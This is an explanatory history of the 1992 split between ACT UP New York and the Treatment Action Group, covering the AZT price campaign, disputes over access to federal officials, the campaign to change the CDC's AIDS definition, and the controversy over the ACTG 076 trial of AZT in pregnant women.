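# The 1992 Split between ACT UP and the Treatment Action Group, and the Charge of Co-optation

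## What was ACT UP, and how did it work both inside and outside government?

The AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, or ACT UP, is a protest group that began in New York in March 1987, when the writer Larry Kramer asked an audience at the city's gay community centre whether they wanted a new organisation devoted to direct action. Chapters formed in other cities and ran their own affairs. The New York chapter spent the next five years forcing changes in how the United States tests and licenses AIDS drugs. It split in January 1992, when the core of its drug-research committee left to found the Treatment Action Group (TAG). Members who stayed accused those who left of having grown too close to the agencies and companies they were supposed to be pressing. Those who left had in fact become close to these organisations, through a way of working that had served ACT UP very well.

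### One drug, at $10,000 a year

HIV destroys the white blood cells, known as T-4 or CD4 cells, that help direct the body's defences. Patients then fall ill with "opportunistic" infections that a healthy person would fight off. From March 1987 until 1991 the only licensed drug that acted on the virus itself was AZT, made by Burroughs Wellcome. AZT slowed the virus but did not stop it. O'Reilly reported in *The Inside Story of the AIDS Drug* (1990) that 19 of the 137 patients on a placebo (a dummy pill) died in the trial that led to AZT's licence, compared with one of the 145 on the drug. By one estimate, a patient with AIDS-related pneumonia lived 21 months with AZT and 12 without it. The side effects could be severe. Some people also distrusted the trial data. Joseph Sonnabend, a doctor who ran community drug trials in New York, found procedural errors in the AZT studies.

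The company charged about $10,000 for a year's supply. A third of ACT UP's members had no health insurance, according to a Schneps Media review of *Let the Record Show*, a history of the group by former member Sarah Schulman.

Anyone who wanted a newer drug had to deal with the federal government. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a drug. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) fund and conduct medical research. One of them, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, directed by Anthony Fauci, was responsible for the AIDS Clinical Trials Group (ACTG), a network that ran most publicly sponsored AIDS drug trials and identified them by number.

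For many patients, a trial was the only way to get treatment, so its design could matter to them as much as its result. ACT UP's *A National AIDS Treatment Research Agenda* (1989) estimated that about 7,000 Americans had entered an AIDS trial, fewer than one in 200 of those infected. Three quarters of the people in ACTG trials were in studies of AZT, a drug that ACT UP estimated half of all people with AIDS could not tolerate. Most of the opportunistic infections had no approved treatment. The agenda likened placebo trials to Russian roulette. Peter Staley, a former bond trader with HIV who became one of ACT UP's best-known organisers, had softened on that point by 1990, when he told O'Reilly that the placebo trial of AZT was "probably the best way in the end".

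### The Monday meeting

ACT UP made its decisions at Monday night meetings that anyone could attend. The ACT UP Oral History Project's *ACT UP Meetings* describes them as starting at seven and often running until eleven. For part of 1990 and 1991, they moved to a bigger hall because the crowd no longer fit in the usual room. Two facilitators, elected by members for six-month terms, kept order under a loosened version of Robert's Rules, the standard American manual for running meetings. Ron Goldberg, a regular, recalled in POZ that the room held stockbrokers in suits and carpenters in flannel.

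ACT UP had no president. Its guide for new chapters explained that it had no paid posts, and that spending more than $100 or using the group's name or logo took a majority vote of "the floor", meaning the members present at a Monday meeting. According to Fight Back's *Glossary of Terms*, a Coordinating Committee handled administration and drew up the agenda. It consisted of the treasurer, the administrator, two at-large members and one person from each committee. The floor often changed the agenda on the night. There was no steering committee above the floor because, according to the London Review of Books, members had a strong aversion to being steered. The bylaws of ACT UP (2023) still make the floor the "sole legitimating and financial authority".

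Members of ACT UP had to agree on little. The group described itself as diverse and non-partisan, "united in anger and committed to direct action to end the AIDS crisis". That description could include both members who wanted faster drug licensing and members who wanted national health care, but it gave no basis for choosing between those goals.

Members also formed affinity groups, small groups that planned their own protests and took responsibility for them without putting them to a vote. Sheldon's *Let the Record Show* reproduces passages from Schulman's book that describe an early example. Gregg Bordowitz and a few others, impatient with the pace of the large meeting, called themselves the Metropolitan Health Association and used the name to get an appointment with New York City's health commissioner. Once the commissioner realised who they were, the police arrested them. People at the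 next Monday meeting were enthusiastic when Bordowitz told them that nobody needed the meeting's permission for this sort of action, and that it was better for the large group not to be accountable for it.

### The Treatment and Data Committee

TAG grew out of ACT UP's Treatment and Data committee, or T+D, which studied drug research and taught the rest of ACT UP what to ask for. According to Fight Back, almost none of the committee's members had scientific training. Iris Long, a chemist in her fifties, was the main exception. She had never met anyone with AIDS before she took the microphone at an ACT UP meeting. She told members that 80 per cent of the trials then in progress were testing AZT, and she wrote weekly briefings for the table at the back of the room. Jim Eigo worked closely with her. Mark Harrington became the committee's most prominent figure, and Staley and David Barr were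 among those who argued its case to companies, officials and ACT UP's members.

They taught themselves from immunology textbooks and set one another homework. In an interview with MEAction, a patients' organisation, Staley admitted that some of ACT UP's early proposals were uneducated and driven more by anger than by thought. He said the turning point came in about the second year. The committee summed up its aim as "drugs into bodies", and some members spoke up at Monday meetings when they felt ACT UP was spending its energy on anything else.

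Protest gave T+D access to officials. In October 1988 about 1,500 activists surrounded FDA headquarters in Maryland. Their demands included quicker drug approval, an end to placebo trials and a wider mix of patients in research, according to WETA's *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters to Demand Action* (2025). From then on the FDA returned ACT UP's calls promptly. Eigo had meanwhile helped write a letter to Fauci proposing that very sick people be allowed to take an experimental drug while its trials were still running. Fauci ignored the letter but later adopted the idea under the name "parallel track". According to Harrington's 1998 speech *From Acting Up to Acts of Congress*, more than 25,000 people got the drug ddI this way before the FDA licensed it in 1991.

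A surrogate marker is a laboratory measure that researchers use in place of illness or death when judging a drug. The usual one for AIDS was the CD4 cell count, which can change within months, so researchers could draw conclusions without waiting for patients to sicken or die. The danger is that a drug may raise the count without improving the patient's health.

Accelerated approval lets a company sell a drug early, based on surrogate-marker evidence, on condition that later studies confirm the benefit. Harrington traced it to the research agenda that T+D took to the international AIDS conference in Montréal in June 1989. By 1998 he thought it had drawn companies into AIDS research but had also left them with less reason to finish their studies once they could sell the drug.

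### The AZT price campaign of 1989

ACT UP usually followed what Schulman calls the inside/outside strategy. A small group first mastered an issue, then took a detailed proposal to the agency or company responsible. If the talks failed, the wider membership protested. Staley told MEAction that civil disobedience was "a tool you use when all your easier tools don't work".

The campaign over the price of AZT shows each stage. Burroughs Wellcome had already cut the price once, by 20 per cent in December 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *Maker of Only AIDS Drug Cuts Price 20%* reported the company's explanation that production had become cheaper. A year's treatment still cost about $8,000. Early in 1989 Staley and Harrington obtained a meeting with the company. Staley attributed the warm welcome, which included "a very nice lunch", to the company's "palpable fear" of a protest. Both sides presented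 their arguments, and Staley recalled in amfAR's *Awards of Courage* (2000) that the visitors also looked over the building with possible protests in mind.

They waited two months for an answer. On 25 April, according to Peace News' *Case study*, four ACT UP members got past security at the North Carolina headquarters and sealed themselves into an office, demanding a cut of at least 25 per cent. The company did not change its position. DigitalNC (1989) records that some local activists were also unhappy with the protest, because they had spent a year on a state bill against AIDS discrimination and felt the New Yorkers had put it at risk. Staley replied that gay men and lesbians in the state seemed to support the protest.

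In August, new federal data showed that AZT delayed illness in people with early symptoms or none, which meant hundreds of thousands of possible new customers. Seventeen AIDS organisations, including ACT UP, jointly called for a lower price. The Los Angeles Times' *AIDS Groups Urge Firm to Lower AZT Price* noted that Fauci had urged doctors to pressure the company and that the New York Times had run an editorial titled "AZT's Inhuman Cost". On 7 September, Congressman Henry Waxman sent the company 27 questions about its costs, according to the Pink Sheet's *Rep. Waxman's AZT Price Inquiry Seeks Cost Breakdown*.

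About two weeks before the final protest, ACT UP and its allies met company representatives again, this time at a hotel because the company would not allow Staley near its headquarters. In an interview reproduced by the Paul Rudolph Institute, Staley recalled telling the representatives about an upcoming demonstration outside the New York Stock Exchange and offering to call it off if the company cut its price. He described their response as a "stonewalling". He did not tell them that he was also planning a protest inside the building.

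On 14 September seven members walked onto the trading floor with the morning rush, dressed as traders and wearing badges from a Greenwich Village shop. On a trial run two days earlier, a real trader had told Staley that his badge number was impossibly high, so the group had new badges made. Five of the members chained themselves to a disused balcony, unrolled a banner reading "Sell Wellcome" and drowned out the opening bell with foghorns. The other two took photographs for the Associated Press. The announced rally followed outside at noon. Burroughs Wellcome cut the price by 20 per cent three days later by Staley's count, or four days later according to the NYC LGBT Historic Sites Project's *ACT UP Demonstration at the New York Stock Exchange*. The cut brought the cost of a year's supply to about $6,400, according to POZ's *All in Good Time*.

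The protest probably brought forward a decision the company already had good reasons to take. Two weeks earlier, Samuel Isaly, a drug-industry analyst, had told the Los Angeles Times that the next move would be a 20 per cent cut, since a lower price would spur demand. The company cut the price by exactly that much, which was less than ACT UP had asked for in April. Staley credited a broad coalition and called the Stock Exchange action "the last push".

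Drug company money was already contentious. The Los Angeles Times' *White House Urges Drug Pricing Restraint* (1989) reported that Burroughs Wellcome had given thousands of dollars to three national AIDS organisations that refused to sign the August statement. It found no explicit bargain between the company and these organisations, but it did find that some of the signatories had earlier turned down the company's donations.

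### Who got into the room

In the AZT campaign, talks alone failed twice, and the lunch would not have happened without the fear of a protest. Protest alone was not enough either. Staley told MEAction that demonstrations got activists into meetings and that their knowledge kept them there. Officials who expected shouting met people with a specific, workable request.

But different people did the two jobs. The officials and executives were mostly white men, and so were the T+D members who met with them. Schulman writes that these negotiators used the executives' fear of the rest of ACT UP, "women, radicals and people of color". According to the London Review of Books, the negotiators implied that the executives should deal with them because they were alike, and because the negotiators could not hold the others back for long. Members who never attended these meetings therefore gave the negotiators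 much of their leverage, and had to rely on them to learn what happened there.

ACT UP's members could vote to authorise a protest, but they could not decide whose calls Fauci returned. Women in ACT UP who wanted to discuss women's illnesses with him got one hour-long meeting after many requests. Moisés Agosto-Rosario, who admired the T+D leaders, noticed that they could get treatments more promising than AZT earlier than other people could. Schulman doubts that the government would have worked with the Latino caucus or a group of lesbians if they had approached it, and she cites the four years it took to get female conditions into the official definition of AIDS. If she is right, sending different negotiators would have made ACT UP fairer but, at least at first, less effective.

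The next big protest gave activists more access but made the problem more acute. In May 1990 about 1,000 activists protested at the NIH campus to demand places for patients and activists in the ACTG, whose meetings had been largely closed to them. They won the Community Constituency Group, a body of more than 30 activists and patients with seats on the ACTG's executive committee and all its research committees. The government paid for their travel to three meetings a year, which community groups could not have afforded. Agosto-Rosario and another member of colour, Robert Vázquez-Pacheco, both worked for the group, so inside access no longer belonged only to T+D. Harrington conceded in 1998 that neither the NIH nor the activists had put enough into training newcomers. He also said that the strain between street protest and a treatment activism he called "elitist and demanding" dated from this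 time. That strain ran through ACT UP's quarrels over the next year and a half.

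## Why did ACT UP New York divide in 1990 and 1991?

ACT UP had quarrelled badly before 1990 without splitting. In December 1989 about 7,000 people demonstrated at St Patrick's Cathedral. The Gotham Center's *The majority of people dying of AIDS were people of color* explains that Cardinal John O'Connor opposed condom use and comprehensive sex education in the city's schools. Some protesters went further than the group had agreed by shouting from the pews, and one threw a communion wafer on the floor. The argument inside ACT UP afterwards was bitter, according to Schneps Media, but members still went to the same restaurant after Monday meetings. In the ACT UP Oral History Project's *Interview of Ron Goldberg* (2004), Goldberg, who later became a facilitator, recalled people on "very different wavelengths" taking up the whole back room and joking together.

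By the middle of 1990, T+D was losing support within ACT UP. Jim Eigo, who had helped devise the parallel track, recalled in the ACT UP Oral History Project's *Interview of Jim Eigo* (2004) that T+D still won nearly all its floor fights, but by something like 60 to 40, where it had once had almost everyone's support. The narrower margin mattered a great deal to Eigo because he did not have HIV and felt entitled to speak to officials about AIDS only with a united group behind him.

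Goldberg and Eigo gave these interviews in 2003 and 2004, more than a decade after the events. Schulman interviewed them and put her own explanation of the split to them. Their recollections are better evidence of how the quarrels felt than of dates and votes.

### The vote on the San Francisco conference

Women in ACT UP wanted to protest at a plenary session of the International AIDS Conference in San Francisco in June 1990. Barr and Harrington urged members on the floor to stop the protest, arguing that ACT UP needed to keep communicating with researchers, and the members voted with them.

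They had a working relationship with AIDS researchers to protect. *Impure Science* (Epstein, 1996), a study of how activists gained a say in AIDS research, describes what came of a chance encounter at the 1989 AIDS conference in Montréal. Susan Ellenberg, the chief statistician for the ACTG trials, asked some ACT UP members for a copy of their research agenda. Much of it dismayed her, but she often found herself asking why the government was not already doing what ACT UP proposed. She showed the agenda to her colleagues and, with Fauci's consent, invited ACT UP and other groups to join the statisticians' discussions of trial design. Epstein also observes that activist theatre, such as serving "Kool-AID" at researchers' speeches in reference to the Jonestown mass suicide, played on researchers' consciences but risked alienating them.

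The women answered that the research Barr and Harrington wanted to protect was "not valid science", because it left women out. Schulman (2021), in *Changing the definition*, gives two reasons for the omission. After thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in the 1960s, drug companies feared being sued if they tested anything on women. Scientists also did not think about women. Women who were excluded from trials had little to gain from better relations with the researchers designing them, and the plenary was a rare chance to address those researchers.

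The vote was also unusual for ACT UP, which let small groups plan their own protests without asking for approval. This time, members voted to tell some of their fellow members not to protest because others thought a protest would harm their talks. The following year, the talks themselves came under attack.

### Access to Fauci

Eigo named Fauci as one of the three officials T+D dealt with most. In PBS's *How Dr. Fauci handled the AIDS crisis*, Barr told Fauci that treatment activists had sought him out because they were sick and clinical research was the only place they might find treatment. Fauci said he had formed long friendships with the activists, and that they had been "sort of like soldiers in the same war".

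Women in ACT UP had managed to get only one hour with Fauci. Rebecca Pringle Smith, a member, remembered hearing that he "liked the men better because they were nice, and the women weren't". She was repeating what people in ACT UP said, so her remark is poor evidence of what Fauci thought, but it does show that some members blamed the women's manners for their lack of access. Eigo, who had no reason to exaggerate the problem, told the ACT UP Oral History Project that officials usually treated him fairly well but "didn't treat everybody fairly well". He said they treated him well because he was articulate and because nobody wanted 300 people sitting in at their hospital.

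Trials also barred people who injected drugs. Richard Elovich, a recovered heroin addict who organised the illegal distribution of clean needles, asked Fauci why. Fauci replied that they were "a noncompliant population", meaning that researchers could not rely on them to take the trial drugs as instructed. Elovich was furious and told Fauci about his own past.

### Two ideas of what ACT UP was for

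These disputes stemmed from a disagreement about the group's purpose. Harrington, Barr and Staley thought it was to get effective drugs to people with HIV as fast as possible. Many of the T+D core had the virus themselves. Goldberg recalled that discussions of long-term aims would end when somebody said, "I'm not going to be here in two years", because there was no answer to that.

Maxine Wolfe, an activist since the feminism of the 1960s, was the best-known advocate of a broader purpose. She did not think medicine could be separated from politics. A new drug was of limited use to someone who could not afford a doctor, whose illness the government did not recognise as AIDS, or whom researchers had kept out of the trial. She also had less faith in the researchers. In a recording from the period included in WNYC Studios' *Women Don't Get AIDS, They Just Die From It*, she told officials that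 she and her colleagues were "not impressed by doctors" because doctors had never cared about women.

Some members went further than Wolfe's point about access. Harrington, in *AIDS Activism as Religious Cult*, a London speech he gave some years after the split, recalled activists who thought T+D's work distracted from struggles against racism, sexism, homophobia and capitalism. His description of these opponents was unsympathetic. But both sides could claim to be faithful to the original group. Goldberg, who got on with everyone, thought "drugs into bodies" had always been central, but that members had also brought other causes with them from the start.

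### The campaign over the definition of AIDS

Wolfe's side had its own campaign, over the official definition of AIDS, which illustrated its argument. The Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the federal agency that tracks outbreaks, kept a list of the illnesses that made an HIV infection count as AIDS, based largely on what doctors saw in gay men. Women with HIV often had other problems, such as cervical cancer, severe pelvic infections or thrush that would not clear up. The Social Security Administration used the same list to decide who was too ill to work, so a woman could be dying of AIDS and have no claim to the disability benefits that a man in her condition received almost automatically.

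*Litigating Risk*, a legal history of the campaign, describes Sandra, a 23-year-old in Manhattan who had a damaged immune system, pelvic inflammatory disease, weight loss and constant vomiting. The agency denied her benefits three times. Her two children were in foster care because she could not afford better housing.

In October 1990 Terry McGovern, a new lawyer, sued the government on behalf of Sandra and other patients. Hundreds of activists protested in Washington the day she filed the suit, with signs reading "Women Don't Get AIDS. They Just Die From It". Police arrested eighteen. Katrina Haslip, who had organised women with HIV in prison, spoke at the protest, risking her probation by leaving New York.

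Wolfe, Haslip and two other ACT UP members met CDC officials in Atlanta on 19 November, after months of asking. The officials agreed that their system was missing women but would not change the list. They said its purpose was to count cases accurately, and that adding pelvic infections and thrush would produce false cases because many women without HIV also had them. They also said that benefits were another agency's responsibility. The CDC had repeatedly asked the Social Security Administration to stop using the list. The activists replied that women with HIV had far more severe and persistent forms of these illnesses, and that the CDC had not waited for years of studies before writing a definition that fitted gay men.

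The CDC's concern about false cases was valid. When protesters returned to Atlanta two weeks later, they largely addressed it by demanding, among other things, that the CDC classify anyone with HIV and a CD4 count under 200 as having AIDS. A count that low was direct evidence of a failing immune system, whatever illness the patient had.

The campaign continued through 1991. ACT UP members sent 20,000 postcards to the home of James Curran, who led the CDC's work on AIDS, each showing his face with a target on it. Curran hung one on his office wall. In June the Social Security Administration acknowledged in proposed new rules that HIV affected women differently, but a woman would still have to prove that her illness stopped her from functioning. The agency received more than 3,000 comments. The CDC's new definition did not take effect until January 1993, the month after Haslip died. It added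 cervical cancer, recurrent pneumonia and the CD4 threshold that the protesters had asked for, but not pelvic infections or thrush.

Schulman counts four years from start to finish, while the AZT price campaign took less than one. The two are hard to compare because Wolfe's group, as she told WNYC Studios, "literally had to convince the federal government that there were women getting HIV", whereas T+D never had to persuade anyone that gay men were getting it. The change also gave an income and medical care to people whom a new drug alone would not have reached.

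The campaign also combined a lawsuit, a detailed proposal, a meeting and a series of protests, which was effectively the inside/outside strategy. McGovern remembered many of ACT UP's men supporting it. Wolfe and her allies were evidently willing to meet with federal officials, which is important context for the proposal that most damaged relations in 1991.

### The moratorium

That proposal was to suspend meetings with federal officials. Eigo recalled the floor telling T+D that "for the next six months, we don't want you talking to Anthony Fauci". He didn't make clear whether the proposal passed. His phrase "being told by the floor" suggests it did, but he also said that T+D won almost every floor fight in this period. Harrington remembered factions that wanted to "disengage from research meetings" altogether, and he linked their mood to protests against two ACTG trials, 076 and 175.

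A moratorium was one of the few ways the floor could control its negotiators. Members could not make Fauci invite them, but they could try to stop any activist from meeting with him until he agreed to see others. The plan's weakness was that the ACTG's committees would keep designing trials whether or not activists attended, and ACT UP had protested at the NIH only the year before to win seats on them.

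T+D members took the idea personally. Eigo said they saw it as a restraint that people without the disease wanted to impose on those "looking a death sentence in the face". Schulman replied that many people with HIV stayed in ACT UP, and that some of those who left for TAG did not have the virus. When she asked Goldberg whether the divide was between members with AIDS and members without it, he answered "not necessarily". HIV status explains much of T+D's anger, but it does not predict very well who took which side.

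The fight over whether T+D should talk to officials made it harder for anybody in ACT UP to do so. Eigo had by then lost interest in drug approval and wanted ACT UP to press the federal government on access to care and disability benefits, the kind of cause Wolfe's side favoured. But he found the floor less and less willing to deal with Washington at all.

### Deaths, disappointment and class

People who lived through 1990 and 1991 also give reasons that have little to do with strategy, most obviously grief. In November 1990 Vito Russo, Ray Navarro and Oliver Johnston died within about a week, and Goldberg recalled that members learned of one death at the funeral for another. Russo, a film historian, had been one of the few people who could speak bluntly at meetings without giving offence. Newcomers took the places of the dead, often without knowing who they had been. Goldberg came to hate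 how somebody at a meeting would announce a name, the room would chant "ACT UP, fight back, fight AIDS" three times, and the agenda would resume.

The drugs had also disappointed people. In his London speech Harrington said that ACT UP had been sustained by "therapeutic utopianism", the belief that a cure was close and enough pressure would bring it closer. T+D had won more power over research than other committees had in their own fields, "so where was the cure?" The next drugs, ddI and ddC, were chemical relatives of AZT, and Epstein writes that few people expected any of them to be an ideal treatment. Each new seat on a government committee therefore made T+D look more important but made no one well. That disappointment probably turned members against meetings as much as any principle did.

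ACT UP's size made its divisions worse. POZ described the group's meetings as "long, loud and loaded with process". As the group grew, committees did more of the work out of sight, and Eigo thought the committees became very mistrustful of one another. In the bigger hall at Cooper Union, Goldberg saw the factions gather on opposite sides of the room. Barr complained that the fights took "all this time and energy" away from work that was succeeding. His complaint is fair, but the members who disagreed with him could only argue their case at meetings because they could not call Fauci directly.

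Schulman suggested to Eigo that class explained much of this. In her account, men from richer families and Ivy League universities had displaced the committee's early members, including Iris Long, a chemist from working-class Queens. Eigo said he had not thought of it that way, then conceded that the idea had some merit. He also said that members had moved to other work. By early 1989 Long was spending all her time on a registry of local drug trials, David Kirschenbaum and Gary Kleinman had moved to state policy, and Elovich had moved to needle exchange. With them gone, T+D worked almost exclusively on drug approval and became "much more technocratic". If he is right, many of the people who might have kept T+D in touch with the rest of ACT UP left for other useful work, without anyone having to push them out.

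The activists' personal manner also mattered. Goldberg liked Staley and thought him very good at his work, but said he "did not have the common touch". He called Harrington an "arrogant intellectual". He thought Wolfe badly wanted the seat at the table that she criticised others for taking, while Harrington and Staley wanted to be able to lead the crowd as she could. Goldberg admitted that this was his "own personal little psychological theory". It would explain why the argument became so bitter, but it hardly explains why the argument began.

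### The same division in San Francisco

ACT UP San Francisco, which was made up of different people, split more than a year before New York did. In September 1990, three months after the city hosted the AIDS conference, members who wanted to concentrate on treatment left to form a second chapter, ACT UP Golden Gate. Those who stayed gave more weight to the social causes of the epidemic. The two sides had also disagreed about the chapter's practice of making decisions by consensus.

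The ACT UP chapters in New York and San Francisco split along much the same lines, which makes it hard to blame the New York split on Wolfe, Harrington or Staley. Epstein describes New York's gay community as more suspicious of medical authority and more drawn to conspiracy theories about AIDS. Martin Delaney, who ran the San Francisco treatment group Project Inform, complained of New York's "anti-AZT hysteria". San Francisco's activists were generally more at ease with their doctors and city government, so on temperament alone their chapter should have been calmer. But in each city, a group formed to demand attention had to decide what to do once scientists began to listen to some of its members.

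The San Francisco case also shows that treatment activists could leave without giving up protest. ACT UP Golden Gate kept the ACT UP name and remained a direct-action group with open meetings.

Eigo spent his last months in ACT UP trying to prevent a split. His final paper for the group proposed a committee to settle disputes between factions before they reached the floor, and he was willing to drop all his other work for it. He was exhausted, and nothing came of the proposal. Staley had already made up his mind. As he recalled in the Treatment Action Group's *Putting TAG on the Map*, the infighting and personal attacks had worn him down, and by July 1991 he was openly telling people they needed somewhere else to go.

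## Were the critics of trials ACTG 076 and ACTG 175 right?

T+D's leaders later cited two drug trials to explain why they had given up on ACT UP. ACTG 076 tested AZT in pregnant women with HIV, and ACTG 175 compared AZT with other drugs and with combinations. In his London speech, Harrington said that some members had interrupted conferences to demand an end to both trials instead of proposing improvements. If they had succeeded, he said, "two of the most dramatic discoveries of the 1990s would never have occurred".

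He was right that both trials produced important results. But the objections to 076 were stronger than he made them sound, and some of the government's advisers had shared them.

### How ACTG 076 worked

A woman with HIV can pass the virus to her baby during pregnancy or birth. In the early 1990s, about 7,000 babies a year were born to infected mothers in the United States, and the CDC estimated that 1,000 to 2,000 of them caught the virus. Officials advised women with HIV to avoid pregnancy or, if they had a baby, not to breastfeed.

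ACTG 076 tested whether AZT could protect the baby from HIV. NIAID's *Clinical Alert* (1994), a notice to doctors from Fauci's institute, describes the design. A woman could enrol if she was 14 to 34 weeks pregnant, had a CD4 count above 200 and had taken no drugs against HIV during the pregnancy. Her doctor also had to judge that she did not need AZT for her own health. Researchers at 59 sites in the United States and France randomly assigned each woman to AZT or a placebo, and neither she nor her doctors knew which she was getting.

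Women in the AZT group took 100 milligrams by mouth five times a day for the rest of the pregnancy. They received it through a drip during labour, and their babies then took it as a syrup every six hours for six weeks.

Newborns carry their mothers' antibodies, so an ordinary HIV test cannot show whether a baby is infected. The researchers instead tried to grow the virus from the baby's blood, at birth and at intervals up to 78 weeks. They counted a baby as infected if at least one sample grew virus.

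The first planned analysis of the results covered April 1991 to 20 December 1993. *Reduction of maternal-infant transmission of human immunodeficiency virus type 1* (1994), the trial's report in the New England Journal of Medicine, says that 477 women had enrolled by then. The researchers knew the HIV status of 363 babies. Thirteen of the 180 in the AZT group had the virus, compared with 40 of the 183 in the placebo group. An independent monitoring board recommended immediately offering AZT to every woman in the trial who was still pregnant and every baby under six weeks old. NIAID agreed and alerted doctors on 22 February 1994.

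Many of the babies were too young for their final tests, so the researchers estimated what share of each group would prove to be infected by 18 months. The estimates were 8.3 per cent with AZT and 25.5 per cent with the placebo. AZT cut the risk by about two thirds, or 17.2 percentage points, which means doctors had to treat about six women to prevent one infection. If AZT did nothing, a difference this large would turn up by chance less than once in 10,000 trials.

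Out of 100 babies whose mothers took AZT, about 17 escaped infection because of the drug and eight caught the virus anyway. The other 75 would have been free of HIV without treatment, but they were exposed to the drug too.

Doctors changed their practice quickly. In one group of American mothers and babies, the share of women taking AZT in pregnancy rose from 22 per cent before March 1994 to 89 per cent afterwards, and the rate of transmission from mother to baby fell from 19 to 8 per cent.

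### The women's case against the trial

The opposition came from ACT UP's Women's Caucus, in which Maxine Wolfe was prominent. Its members called the trial "bad science" and "unethical". One of their main objections, Epstein explains, was that the trial seemed to put fetuses ahead of adult women. They argued that people in AIDS medicine noticed women only as "vectors" who might infect men or as "vessels" for babies. Schulman asks in the title of a chapter on the trial whether women are "vectors of infection" or people with AIDS. The Wellcome Collection catalogue dates the chapter to April 1991.

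The history of AIDS research gave the critics good reason to think so. Until 1986, researchers routinely barred women of childbearing age from trials, whether or not they were pregnant, in case the drugs harmed a fetus. Many continued to do so after the NIH changed its rules. Some women with AIDS offered to be sterilised and were still turned away. Activists in New York calculated in 1991 that women made up only 6.7 per cent of participants in ACTG trials. The same network was now seeking hundreds of women with HIV because they were pregnant, and it was offering AZT for the sake of the fetus.

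The plan also ended the mother's treatment when the baby was born. In an earlier safety study of AZT in pregnancy, NIAID had planned to stop the mothers' AZT after delivery and try to find them places in other trials. Stopping was a medical concern as well as a symbolic one. Doctors disagreed about whether healthy patients should save AZT for later, because HIV gradually becomes resistant to it. A woman who took the drug for several months to protect her baby might benefit less from it when she fell ill.

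The placebo was a separate problem, because federal guidelines at the time recommended AZT for anyone with a CD4 count below 500, and 41 per cent of the women who enrolled had counts between 200 and 500. Half of the participants received the placebo, so roughly one woman in five went without a drug that the government recommended at her CD4 count. The requirement that her doctor see no need for AZT gave some protection, but it relied heavily on the doctor's judgement.

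This was probably the best argument against the placebo in 1991, but it became much weaker two years later. Concorde, a large European trial, tested AZT in people who had HIV but no symptoms. Of those who started the drug immediately, 92 per cent were alive after three years, compared with 93 per cent of those who waited. The women on the placebo in ACTG 076 had probably lost very little, though neither that trial's designers nor its critics could have known this when enrolment began.

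### The FDA's advisers objected first

In September 1990, seven months before the first woman enrolled, a panel of outside experts reviewed a draft of ACTG 076 for the FDA and voted against going ahead with it as written. *AZT Perinatal HIV Indication Phase III Protocol*, in the drug-industry newsletter Pink Sheet, reports that eight of the nine members present thought the animal safety data inadequate. They also thought the existing data too weak to suggest that AZT could stop a mother from infecting her fetus. FDA staff also spoke against the draft.

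The panel's doubts mattered for consent because a pregnant woman can weigh a risk only if someone can describe it to her, and the experts were saying that nobody could describe this one yet.

They asked for changes to the draft of ACTG 076, in which treatment started at 36 weeks of pregnancy or later and the goal was to reduce HIV transmission from 30 to 20 per cent. Three members wanted treatment to start in the second trimester. Others asked for a small pilot study, or for long-term checks on the babies' development. In the final version, treatment started as early as 14 weeks, and the trial admitted women with CD4 counts between 200 and 500, whom the draft had excluded.

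The panel asked for the earlier start months before the protests of 1991, and there is little sign that the protests changed the design further. Protesters may have obtained some information. *ACT UP Update*, a newsletter, reported in June 1992 that "we had to pressure for data from the first 30 women". The quotation comes from *Nightmare On AZT Street*, an article hostile to AZT that should be read with caution, but it suggests that at least some critics were trying to monitor the trial as well as end it.

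The newsletter also said that enrolment was so slow that the trial might take ten years, by which time AZT would be obsolete. The trial produced a result 20 months later, when AZT was still the most widely used drug against HIV.

### Who spoke for women with HIV?

The argument over 076 was most damaging at a meeting of the ACTG. In Epstein's account, members of the Women's Caucus, most of them white, attacked the planned trial, and several African-American women helping to run it denounced them. Black and Latino members of the Community Constituency Group, a body of patients and activists who had recently won seats in the ACTG, then accused ACT UP of racism, and the meeting ended in chaos.

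Harrington made a more serious charge in 1998. He said that the women from ACT UP had tried to prevent ACTG researchers from meeting the Community Constituency Group to discuss 076. Black and Latina women had just gained a voice in this research, he said, and a faction of ACT UP tried to "stifle the exchange of information" about a trial that concerned those women's communities. He called this "ethical arrogance".

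Epstein's version shows only that the women shouted down a trial at the meeting, not that they tried to stop the meeting, and Harrington was describing opponents seven years after falling out with them. Neither man reports what the women hoped to achieve by interrupting. They may have thought the researchers would use the meeting to claim community approval for a trial already decided on. That would explain the interruption, but it wouldn't make it fair to the people who had come to listen.

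The women from ACT UP had a weak claim to speak for those ACTG 076 affected. Only 19 per cent of the mothers who enrolled were white and non-Hispanic. The activists' distrust of researchers was also common in Black communities, where many remembered the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. In one survey of Black churchgoers, 35 per cent thought AIDS might be a form of genocide. But people with more reason than most to be suspicious of the trial had chosen to hear about it.

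Pregnant women with HIV had not elected the members of the Community Constituency Group either. Michelle Roland, a treatment activist in San Francisco, later admitted to Epstein, "I never represented 'people with AIDS.' I represented activists." The same was true of nearly everyone in the dispute, including T+D.

T+D had a useful test for trials like 076. Jim Eigo had argued in 1989 that every group in a trial should help answer a question of real importance to people with the disease. Whether AZT would protect a baby was clearly such a question for a woman who planned to have one. Rebecca Denison, who has HIV and gave birth to twins without taking AZT, spoke with more than 100 HIV-positive women about pregnancy after going public in 1995. She recalls in *HIV Testing and Perinatal Transmission* that some of them were considering having a child. The Women's Caucus was right that 076 would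 do little for a mother's own illness, but it could still help protect her baby, which she wanted very much.

477 women agreed to take part, which is some evidence that they thought so too. But people with HIV often joined trials to get medical care they could not get elsewhere, so the evidence is not conclusive.

### Which objections did the result answer?

The trial's results largely allayed the fear of immediate harm. Three women in each group stopped treatment because of side effects. Women in the two groups had similar CD4 counts six months after giving birth. Babies in the AZT group had slightly fewer red blood cells at first, but none needed a transfusion for it, and the difference was gone by 12 weeks. Birth defects were equally common in both groups.

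Six months was too short to show whether AZT would later work less well for the mothers. The trial also could not rule out late effects on the children, which mattered most for the majority who would never have caught HIV. NIAID told doctors that these long-term risks were unknown and warned that the result applied only to women like those in the trial. The trial could not show how much of the benefit came from treating the mother in pregnancy, the mother in labour or the newborn.

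Women's groups continued to raise these points. *Spirits* (1995), NWAP's newsletter for women with HIV, complained that the excitement over 076 had drowned out concerns about long-term effects and about women with low CD4 counts or a history of taking AZT. Those were fair criticisms of how people used the result. The newsletter also complained that researchers had ended the trial early, but this was a much weaker criticism, since continuing would have meant giving more women placebos after the trial had shown that AZT worked.

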